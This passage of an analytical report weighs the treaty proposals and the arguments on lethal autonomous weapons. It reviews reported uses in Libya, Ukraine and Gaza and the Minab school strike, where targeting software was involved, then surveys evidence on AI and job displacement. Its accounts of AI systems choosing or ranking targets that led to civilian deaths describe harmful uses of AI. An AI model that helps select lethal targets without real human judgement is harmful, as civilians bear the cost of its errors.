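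This first tier largely repeats legal prohibitions that already apply to any weapon. Russia, which sees no convincing case for new prohibitions, could accept most of it without giving anything up. Supporters of the tier can answer that general rules are hard to apply to a new technology, and that a rule about foreseeable effects makes clear what commanders must be able to show before they launch.

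The ICRC (2026) wants the first tier to go further. Its working paper for the final session recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It would restrict the others to military objectives "by nature", meaning objects that are military in themselves, such as tanks and military radars. A bridge or a school can become a lawful target because of how an enemy uses it, but detecting that would require a weapon to interpret the situation, which is much harder than recognising a tank. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, likewise wants a treaty that prohibits some systems and regulates others. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit systems that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews.

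The ICRC's proposal could allow the naval gun and the radar-hunting munition to stay in service, because their targets, missiles and military radars, are military by nature. The munition might still kill soldiers operating the radar, but its target would be the radar. The proposal would ban a drone that searched for and attacked people, however accurately it recognised combatants. This ban is the main practical difference between the proposals, and it rests partly on a moral objection to machines killing people, which better technology would not remove.

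The expert group did not adopt the ICRC's additions as part of an agreed prohibition, and the November 2026 review conference gave the group two more years to work on an instrument. Neither the draft's first tier nor the ICRC's would cover software that recommends targets to an officer who approves them in seconds, because the definition they both use excludes it.

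## The arguments about autonomous weapons and the record of their use

Critics object to autonomous weapons on legal, moral and strategic grounds. Defenders answer that these weapons could spare civilians and that armies need them. Several arguments on both sides apply equally to software that recommends targets to an officer, which has played a part in far more reported deaths than autonomous weapons have.

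### The law of war

The legal argument against autonomous weapons is that a commander who uses one among civilians cannot rely on it to comply with international humanitarian law. The law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm proportionate and take precautions. According to the argument, these duties require judgement about the particular situation, but an autonomous weapon only compares sensor readings with a stored profile.

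*The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021), by Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes some of the difficulties of using autonomous weapons lawfully. It can be hard to tell a fighter in civilian clothes from a farmer carrying a rifle to defend his land. The law also forbids attacks on soldiers who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. Software might notice a soldier throwing down his rifle, but it could easily mistake an unconscious soldier still holding his rifle for a threat. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the value of destroying a target depends on the commander's plans, which can't be seen on camera.

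Nasu nevertheless thinks armies can use these weapons lawfully. He argues that the law binds commanders, who can make the necessary judgements before launch. If a commander has made sure that a valley contains no civilians, the drone she sends there does not need to recognise one. The valley has to stay free of civilians while the drone is flying, so this works best for short missions over small areas. It does little to protect soldiers who surrender, since they can do that anywhere. Nasu accepts that knowingly using a weapon that cannot spare them may amount to an order to give no quarter, which the law prohibits. His argument is a good defence of weapons that attack missiles or radars, but it is less convincing for weapons that target people.

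### Responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly answer for a wrongful killing by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. In outline, his argument is:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone bears responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for choices they could not predict, as long as they warned the army about this.
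3. The commander is not responsible for choices that she neither made nor controlled.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Most replies dispute the third premise. Nasu holds that commanders are always accountable for the weapons they use, even weapons that no one supervises. A commander does wrong by releasing a weapon whose behaviour she cannot foresee, much as a man is at fault for letting a dangerous dog loose in a playground, even though the dog chooses whom to bite.

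That deals with reckless commanders, but a careful one might take every reasonable precaution and the weapon might still kill a family. Wars already cause such deaths, as when a shell with a faulty fuse lands in a village, and few people conclude that artillery is immoral. Sparrow's defenders would say that the shell did not select the village. The dispute therefore depends on whether a weapon's selection of a target is more like a malfunction or a decision. "Malfunction" seems closer for today's weapons, which match sensor readings to a profile, though Sparrow was mainly concerned with more sophisticated machines.

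Armies can also lose track of responsibility when an officer approves every strike. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It was part of a wave of strikes on more than 85 targets, and a senior American official said at the time that machine learning had helped to find them. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When journalists asked whether AI had been involved, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of it and then that the military had "no way of knowing", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, notes that military reviews of such deaths have not examined the technology used in choosing targets. An army that keeps no record of what its software contributed cannot find out whether the software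 was at fault.

### Dignity

The argument from dignity would apply even if autonomous weapons made no mistakes. On this view, killing someone can be justified only if a person understands what is at stake and decides to do it. A machine cannot understand this, so it treats the people it kills as objects that fit a description. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots appeals to this idea in a joint statement with Human Rights Watch, warning that autonomous weapons could "undermine human dignity".

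Nasu replies that armies have long killed people they cannot see. The crew of a long-range gun knows nothing about the individuals its shells hit. He asks why a drone that attacks only fighters would be less humane than a barrage that also kills bystanders, and thinks the people making the objection should answer that question.

One possible answer is that the gun crew at least chose where and when to fire, though a commander who releases a drone over one trench makes almost the same choice. The difference is much larger when the drone spends hours searching a province for anyone who matches its profile. Better technology would not resolve the objection, which is that a person should make the decision, whoever is killed. Anyone who holds this view has to say how many additional deaths they would accept to keep the decision with a person.

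### Escalation and cheap killing

Machines can react to each other faster than a person can read a message. According to the escalation argument, this speed is dangerous because rival armies will place autonomous weapons within range of each other, and some will misread what they detect. Suppose a patrolling drone mistakes a signal flare for a missile launch and fires at the ship that sent it up. The ship's weapons fire back, and a minute later both countries have casualties, although neither had decided to fight.

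Finance has a partial precedent. In May 2010 automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by close to a trillion dollars in under an hour, though prices recovered most of the loss the same day. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall this fast, but nobody can halt both sides of a battle.

However, governments decide where to put their weapons and what may trigger them. They can restrict a ship's gun to firing at incoming missiles and keep armed drones out of disputed waters. A government may also find it easier to overlook the loss of a drone than the death of a pilot. These safeguards depend on restraint during a crisis, when each side may fear that its weapons will be useless unless it fires first.

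Mass killing has usually required many people to carry it out, and they need pay and can refuse. If autonomous weapons remove that requirement and become cheap to produce, the argument goes, a small group could kill on the scale of an army. The UN human rights office has warned that such weapons could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations, according to Anews.

States, however, have never needed autonomous weapons to kill large numbers of people with a small force. In March 1945 a few thousand American airmen killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night. The argument is therefore better as a warning about armed groups than about great powers. A small group would still have to launch thousands of drones unnoticed and get them past any defences, so the argument depends on how cheap and easy to conceal the drones become.

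Software already lets militaries choose targets with far fewer people. Airwars reports a claim by Vice Admiral Whitworth, who ran the American agency for satellite intelligence, that a 20-person team using AI had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He was promoting the AI programme and the comparison is loose, but even a much smaller gain in efficiency would let an army attack far more places with the same staff.

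### The case for autonomous weapons

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots could in time obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians because they are frightened, exhausted or angry about a dead friend. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait until it is certain before it fires, even if the enemy destroys it first. It could also record what the soldiers around it do. If Arkin is right, a ban on autonomous weapons would lead to more civilian deaths.

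Arkin's case requires software that recognises people and objects at least as well as a soldier would. In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven, the main American targeting software, identified objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, against 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer software may well do better. The figures also combine different kinds of error, and overlooking an enemy tank does not in itself harm civilians. Arkin's argument depends on how often software mistakes a civilian for a soldier, which an overall accuracy score does not measure.

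Whether a robot spared civilians would also depend on its orders. An army that wanted to protect civilians could set its drones to hold fire in doubtful cases, but one that wanted to massacre them could use drones without the risk that soldiers would refuse.

A more practical reason for armies to want autonomy is that an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reports that during fighting in 2020, a Turkish jamming system neutralised the drones of the commander Khalifa Haftar, while his opponents had weapons programmed to attack without a data link.

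This shows that a drone needs some ability to act without its pilot, but it doesn't need to choose its own target. Software can finish an attack on a target the pilot has already marked, and a drone with no marked target can turn back. Commanders would object that turning back means losing the attack. Where the enemy jams a whole stretch of the front, pilots may never get a drone close enough to mark a target.

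Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law, which already bans indiscriminate weapons, is sufficient. Nasu adds that arms treaties work only when states share an interest in them and the weapon's drawbacks for those states outweigh its benefits. He expects rules driven by fear of an unfamiliar technology to be short-lived.

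Supporters of new rules reply that existing law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. This gap is smaller than it sounds, because the person who launches the weapon still has those duties. Their better argument is that the law leaves many questions open, such as how long an officer must examine a target or whether an army must record its use of AI.

### Libya

The first widely reported use of an autonomous weapon against people rests on a few sentences from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that flies at its target and explodes. Its users can steer it by hand or let its software recognise targets.

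The panel documented that Turkey had supplied the Kargu-2 in breach of an arms embargo. It did not establish which attacks used the Kargu-2 and which used ordinary drones, or report that anyone let a Kargu-2 choose a target. A weapon programmed to work without a data link can still have a pilot when the link is available. The manufacturer denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously at all, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021).

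The panel also did not attribute any deaths to it. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reads the report as implying that soldiers were probably killed. A Verge article, reprinted in the ICRC's collection of teaching cases, says that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the panel's text, however, those casualties are Pantsir air-defence systems, vehicles that carry missiles and guns, though people may have died in them.

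The Libyan case is good evidence that an armed force had a weapon the panel believed could find and attack people on its own. It is weak evidence that the weapon did so, and even weaker evidence that it killed anyone that way.

### Ukraine

Drones that steer themselves for part of an attack are in use on the Ukrainian front, but many of them are not autonomous weapons. Anews notes that public information does not always show how involved a person was in a particular attack. Counts of drones with AI on board therefore do not measure how many targets software has chosen.

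Every Ukrainian drone maker interviewed for Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) said it leaves the final decision to strike to a person because the risk to civilians is too high. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the drone company Aero Center, told the outlet that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. These companies have an obvious reason to present themselves as responsible, and they cannot speak for what soldiers do with modified drones. But they also have a commercial reason for caution, because an unreliable targeting system wastes drones.

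The manufacturers' account does not cover Russia. The evidence on the Russian drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia is more specific than the evidence from Libya, because it concerns one attack and distinguishes what the operators decided from what the software did. It still depends on inferring what happened inside the drone.

### Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army was using an AI program called Lavender to find people to kill in Gaza. The program ranked Gaza's whole population by how likely each person was to be a militant, according to +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*. Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such systems. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and that the army relied on it almost completely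 in the war's first weeks, according to Dawn, which republished the investigation.

In the most disputed passage, which Longreads (2024) quotes, one officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The army approved this knowing that Lavender made what it regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved the whole list in about five weeks of full-time work. These sums illustrate the scale but do not count deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list.

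The officers also described a second program, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when a marked man entered his family's home. The army then bombed the house, often at night. Abraham told Democracy Now! that whole families died because the army combined these programs with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy. Fortune (2024) reported that before the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, the army had reserved such assassinations for senior operatives it had carefully assessed.

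The Israeli military rejects much of this. In a reply quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it says that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives "eligible to attack". In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2024), it denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and says that analysts must verify each target independently. It also denies having had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, the military had earlier acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

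Parts of both accounts could be true. An army can require analysts to examine every target while its officers spend 20 seconds on each. But the army's denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist contradicts the officers' description of Lavender. Testimony from six people with first-hand experience is substantial evidence, though they are anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the program. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

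If the officers are right, a person approved each of these strikes, so Lavender was a decision-support system. The critics' arguments about judgement and dignity still apply, because someone who looks at a name for 20 seconds to check that the target is male has not weighed whether he may lawfully be attacked or what his death would mean.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Published death tolls range from more than 150 to over 170, and most of the dead were children. The missile was not an autonomous weapon, because people had chosen the target in advance and a Tomahawk used this way flies to the coordinates it receives.

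In the war on Iran, American forces chose targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence to suggest targets and recommend weapons. Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets by importance, according to Military Times. Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but Maven does not count as one as long as officers approve the strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. By the 38th day they had hit more than 13,000, according to a White House count reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

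The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base, but a wall had separated it from the base for about ten years, and it had its own website. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on a Bloomberg investigation, describes how the military missed this. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders who later reviewed the target all assumed it was a military site. Diplomacy had collapsed shortly before the attack, so they had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. The regional command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team looked at the site.

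Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the school strike in Iran. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials say the base would have come from a list that human analysts had built over decades. Klare, citing a preliminary military assessment, writes that the site had been put on an AI-generated list without enough human supervision. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Bloomberg was reporting by October that Pentagon investigators counted over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old images.

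These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Analysts may have listed the base years earlier, and Maven then included it among the day's targets. The New Indian Express also reports that some military staff expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir says this was not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements could be true, which would explain why nobody checked the intelligence. People tend to check less when they believe software has already checked, which is known as automation bias. After the strike, Palantir reportedly developed a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

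Minab also gives Arkin some support, because better software might have saved the children. His usual explanation for unlawful killing does not fit, however, since the analysts were not frightened or angry. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible, but the military had AI in its targeting system that day and nobody used it to run the search.

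Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to meet the legal duty to take all feasible precautions. Four months after the strike, the American government had not directly accepted blame or released its findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). In October, Pentagon officials were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The officers' individual responsibility therefore remains unclear, though nobody disputes that people approved the target.

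### Autonomy, software and orders

The roles of autonomy, the targeting software and the orders given can be roughly compared by asking what would have changed without each of the first two, or under different orders. The available evidence is not enough to assign each a percentage of these deaths.

The reported killings in Gaza and Minab would have happened without autonomous weapons, because officers approved the targets. Investigators have not firmly traced any death in Libya to a weapon that chose its own victim. The strike in Zaporizhzhia is a stronger case of software choosing a target, and there may be others on the Ukrainian front that left no usable evidence. The documented harm from autonomy is therefore small, but the actual harm could be considerably greater.

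Targeting software probably made a much larger difference, particularly in Gaza. An army that investigated each person by hand could hardly have marked 37,000 people within weeks. The effect in Minab is less certain. The mistaken record existed before the software used it, and the military might have bombed the site without Maven. But it would probably have attacked fewer places that day, giving its reviewers more time for each.

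Both cases depended on human orders. According to the officers, Israeli commanders accepted a 10 per cent error rate, allowed cursory checks and had men bombed in their homes. American leaders chose the size and speed of the opening attack on Iran. They had also dismantled much of the military's work on protecting civilians, a change ProPublica connects to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality". Lawfare blames the way the Pentagon selects targets rather than the use of AI in doing so. The Nation concludes from Gaza that the danger comes from machines that follow human orders.

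That conclusion is right about who gave the orders, but it understates what the software made possible. A commander cannot sensibly order 1,000 strikes in a day if her staff can prepare only 50. The orders and the software each multiplied the other's effect, so blaming one does not rule out the other as a cause.

A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the Lavender strikes or the bombing in Minab. Campaigners can cite both as evidence of what happens when human judgement becomes a formality, but the case for a ban rests mostly on deaths that autonomous weapons might cause in the future.

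## Job displacement: how it works and what the data show

Researchers have far more data on AI and jobs than on autonomous weapons, but like the investigators in Minab, they can see what happened and disagree about how much AI contributed. Some large American employers have hired fewer young people for work that AI can do. Economists dispute whether AI is the reason, and studies of whole economies have so far found no overall loss of jobs.

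### Displacement, layoffs and unemployment

Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks who spend much of the day summarising claims, and then buys software that writes the summaries. This is displacement because the software has taken over work the clerks did, even though none of them has lost a job yet.

The insurer could now lay off 20 clerks. If ten clerks retire or leave each year, it could instead stop replacing them, and after two years it would also have 80 clerks without having laid off anyone. This kind of reduced hiring mostly hurts people looking for a first job, who may never learn that the jobs existed.

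Unemployment statistics count people who have no job and are looking for one. A laid-off clerk who starts work at a hospital the following week hardly affects the figures, and a clerk who gives up looking is no longer counted. Unemployment can therefore stay low while firms automate tasks and lay people off.

The labour share is the part of a country's income that goes to workers. Most of the rest goes to the owners of machines, software, buildings and other capital. The labour share can fall even while everyone has a job and wages are rising. If national income grows from 100 to 120 and the labour share drops from 60 to 55 per cent, workers' income rises from 60 to 66, while the rest rises from 40 to 54. Some writers worry about such a shift mainly because workers have less bargaining power when employers need them less.

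A news report about layoffs is therefore weak evidence of rising unemployment, and low unemployment is weak evidence that AI has displaced nobody.

### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, and Pascual Restrepo developed an influential model of how automation affects work. It treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may take over while people keep the others. In its simplest form:

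wage bill = labour's share of tasks × output

Automation affects the wage bill, the total that employers pay their workers, in two ways. It lowers labour's share of tasks, meaning the share of the economy's tasks, weighted by value, that people do rather than machines. It also makes production cheaper, which raises output and therefore demand for the tasks people still do. Whether workers gain or lose as a group depends on which effect is larger.

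Suppose output is 100 and people do 60 per cent of the tasks, so the wage bill is 60. AI takes over a tenth of the tasks people do, which cuts labour's share of output to 54 per cent. If output rises by 5 per cent, to 105, the wage bill is 0.54 × 105, or 56.7. Workers as a group lose 5.5 per cent of their pay even though the economy has grown. Output would have to rise by 11.1 per cent to keep the wage bill at 60.

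The growth in output needed to keep the amount of human work constant rises quickly as AI takes over more tasks. If AI takes over a fraction *d* of human tasks, output has to grow by *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 per cent for a fifth of tasks and 100 per cent for half.

New tasks for people, such as designing websites, which nobody did for a living in 1980, can also close the gap. With output at 105, a labour share of 57.1 per cent would restore a wage bill of 60, so new human tasks would have to recover a little over half of the six percentage points lost to AI.

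In the model, mediocre technology can be worse for workers than brilliant technology. A machine that does a task far more cheaply than a person may raise output enough to leave workers better off overall, while one that is barely cheaper takes over the same task and adds almost nothing to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these barely cheaper machines "so-so" technologies. A chatbot that annoys customers but costs slightly less than a call centre would be an example.

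The equation does not determine who bears a fall in the wage bill. A 5.5 per cent fall could mean that everyone takes a pay cut of that size, or that about one worker in 18 loses their job while the others keep their pay.

Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, work through a similar calculation for a single occupation. Ten units of software and ten of analysts' time produce ten reports, and an upgrade then doubles what the software can do. With the same analyst time, output rises to about 13.3 reports if software and analysts depend heavily on each other, and to about 14.8 if software can easily replace analysts.

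All the analysts stay busy only if customers want those extra reports. If customers still want ten, the firm needs only about 6.7 units of analysts' time if the software depends on them, and fewer than two if it can easily replace them. But cheaper reports may attract many more customers. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian economist who argued that using coal more efficiently could increase total consumption.

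### What "exposure" measures

Most studies of AI and employment start by scoring occupations for exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI could do or is already used for. One widely used score is based on task lists from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and on ratings of whether a language model could substantially reduce the time each task takes. Computing and mathematical work scores about 0.74 on this scale, compared with about 0.07 for construction. Other scores use records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do.

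High exposure does not mean that a job will disappear, because the score can be the same whether AI helps someone do a task or takes it over. The score also treats an occupation's tasks as fixed, although employers change them. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to score the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. From the third quarter of 2023, the average exposure of advertised work declined. About 52 per cent of the decline came from employers advertising different jobs, and 39.5 per cent from employers changing the tasks within similar jobs. Counts of lost jobs would not include changes within a job, such as an employer replacing half of an accountant's duties while she keeps her title.

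Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and asked them to imagine needing extra capacity for entry-level tasks, randomly assigning each manager either standardised or complex ones. Managers given complex tasks were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. This supports the view that beginners are vulnerable because of the tasks they usually get rather than because they are young. But the survey measured intentions, and managers may act differently when spending real money.

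### The hiring gap among young Americans

Some of the earliest signs of job loss appeared on freelance platforms, where clients can stop commissioning work without dismissing anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes a study in which writing jobs on one platform fell by 2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent while demand for writing and translation fell. The speed of the change makes AI a likely cause, but freelancers on these platforms are a small part of the workforce.

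The most closely watched evidence on employees comes from ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT's release.

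Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. This shortfall was 15 per cent in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

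The 19 per cent shortfall came from weaker hiring, as when an insurer stops replacing clerks who leave. The rate at which young people left or lost jobs in the most exposed occupations fell, and by at least as much as in the least exposed ones. Almost half of the shortfall is growth that the exposed occupations missed, so the figure doesn't mean that 19 per cent of young workers lost their jobs.

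Base pay changed little by comparison, though the payroll records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. However, one group of economists, cited in Catrinescu's *The Capability Transfer* (2026), estimates that American graduates' pay advantage has narrowed since 2022, and that displacement of tasks in exposed occupations explains about 28 per cent of the change.

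The strongest evidence that AI contributed to the gap comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, but found no such pattern where people mostly use it to support their own work. A general slump in hiring would not obviously cause this difference. However, the study's main measure of use covers only one company's chatbot and dates from early 2025, after part of the decline had already happened.

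They describe the gap without claiming to have proved that AI caused it. In their own checks, the gap for young workers between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed is about 18 percentage points, but it halves to about 9 once they allow for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case removing the effect of education also removes part of the effect of AI. The payroll data don't show which explanation is right, so the two figures are best treated as a range.

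A bigger difficulty is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. The payroll sample contains mostly larger firms and leaves out any founded since 2021. In a summary of their work, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. The survey comparison also ends before the gap's most recent growth. The 19 per cent figure is well measured for the firms in the payroll sample, but it will remain uncertain for the country as a whole until newer national data arrive.

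### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that economists have been too quick to blame AI. They think remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and slower to learn, so firms prefer people who already know the job. The occupations most suited to remote work are largely the ones most exposed to AI. Software developers are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. The rank correlation is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

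Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered AI exposure alone, comparing occupations well above the average with those well below it, high exposure predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. Suitability for remote work predicted a similar fall. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a size they could not distinguish from zero. Temple University (2026) reports that its economist Joshua Mask, in a working paper, also points to remote work and finds no consistent negative effect in AI-exposed occupations.

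Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same remote-work measure to the payroll data, and the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank only from about 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

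The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data rather than the calculation. Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and advertisements, and identified junior workers by their position and work history. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and identified them by age. Payroll records are better evidence that someone has a job, but the CVs cover four countries and many more firms, so neither source is clearly better for this question.

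The two causes may also have worked together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work split office jobs into routine tasks that machines could then do. Steele and Cruz describe a supporting study, which found that firms that had moved further towards remote work during the pandemic later mentioned AI more often in their job advertisements. If so, some of the decline in junior hiring would not have happened without both.

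Lambert and Schindler see their result as good news because managers can learn to train beginners remotely. They think a decline driven by AI would need stronger remedies. Their claim covers only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, and they do not rule out large effects of AI on work in general.

### Interest rates and the timing of the decline

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found that exposed jobs had weakened before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which suggests that ChatGPT did not start the decline. They used monthly unemployment insurance records from every state to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupational group were to claim benefits.

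Workers in occupations exposed to AI are usually 20 to 80 per cent less likely to claim unemployment benefits than other workers. This gap narrowed from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters after 2022. The increase in claims from exposed occupations began months before ChatGPT's release and levelled off afterwards. In a separate analysis of more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, Frank and colleagues found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. This decline also began before ChatGPT's release.

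Rising interest rates are one possible explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to borrow and expand. Fortune reports that economists at Google raised this objection to the first version of the payroll study. In the insurance data, the shrinking advantage of exposed workers closely tracked the Federal Reserve's rate. Once Frank and colleagues accounted for the rate, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

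However, unemployment insurance claims are a poor test of whether firms have stopped hiring beginners. A graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim, so if AI displaces people mainly by reducing hiring, most of those affected are missing from these records. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they turned to LinkedIn profiles. The profiles are better evidence on graduates, but their job histories end in December 2024.

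The payroll data also show an early decline. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, and among young workers their advantage over the least exposed grew by about 13 percentage points. It has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, returning exposed occupations to their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. This early part is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, but a return to normal does not explain the further 17-point fall, which continued for more than three years afterwards.

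Interest rates do not easily explain the gap either. It kept widening after rates peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates barely changes it. That check is weaker than it looks, because the available measure of sensitivity comes from pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. AI looks like a more plausible cause of the changes in 2025 and 2026 than of those in 2022, when few firms had used it seriously.

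### Why national figures show no effect

Economists in Denmark linked surveys of who uses AI at work to government records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found little effect on either. Frank and colleagues describe a second round of the Danish research, which still found no measurable effect on earnings, even though in workplaces that supported chatbots nearly everyone used them. They also describe an American study that found slightly higher wages in occupations that use more AI, and no decline in employment or job openings.

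These results can be right even if the gap among young workers is real. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and in November 2022 about 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. The 11 per cent fall in employment among young workers in those occupations therefore amounts to at most about 0.6 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent over the same period, so a loss of that size would be easy to miss in the total.

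The Danish research also tracked earnings and hours, which are good measures for people who have work but may be much less informative about people whom firms never hired. Still, if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, someone should have found it by now in wages, hours or total employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined the payroll data and report no widespread displacement either.

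Evidence from individual firms is mixed. Steele and Cruz describe a study of nearly 22,000 firms by the financial company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs. The firms that spent most on AI increased their staff by 10.2 per cent over the next two years, mainly in entry-level roles. But the heaviest spenders paid only about $33 per employee a month, which seems too little to have caused that much growth. More likely, firms that were about to grow also bought AI.

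International evidence doesn't consistently show that junior workers are affected most. Rost and Stephany cite research on 110 economies in which job advertisements for exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. In Germany, another group found that exposed young workers did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the group considered the recession the main cause. Catrinescu reports the OECD's view that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited".

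### What the layoff counts measure

The American outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes a monthly count of the job cuts employers announce, sorted by the reasons they give. From January to October 2026, employers attributed 121,401 cuts to AI, including 1,265 in October. The monthly figure rose to 20,992 in November, bringing the year's total to 142,393. That is about 21 per cent of all announced cuts, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German article on the figures.

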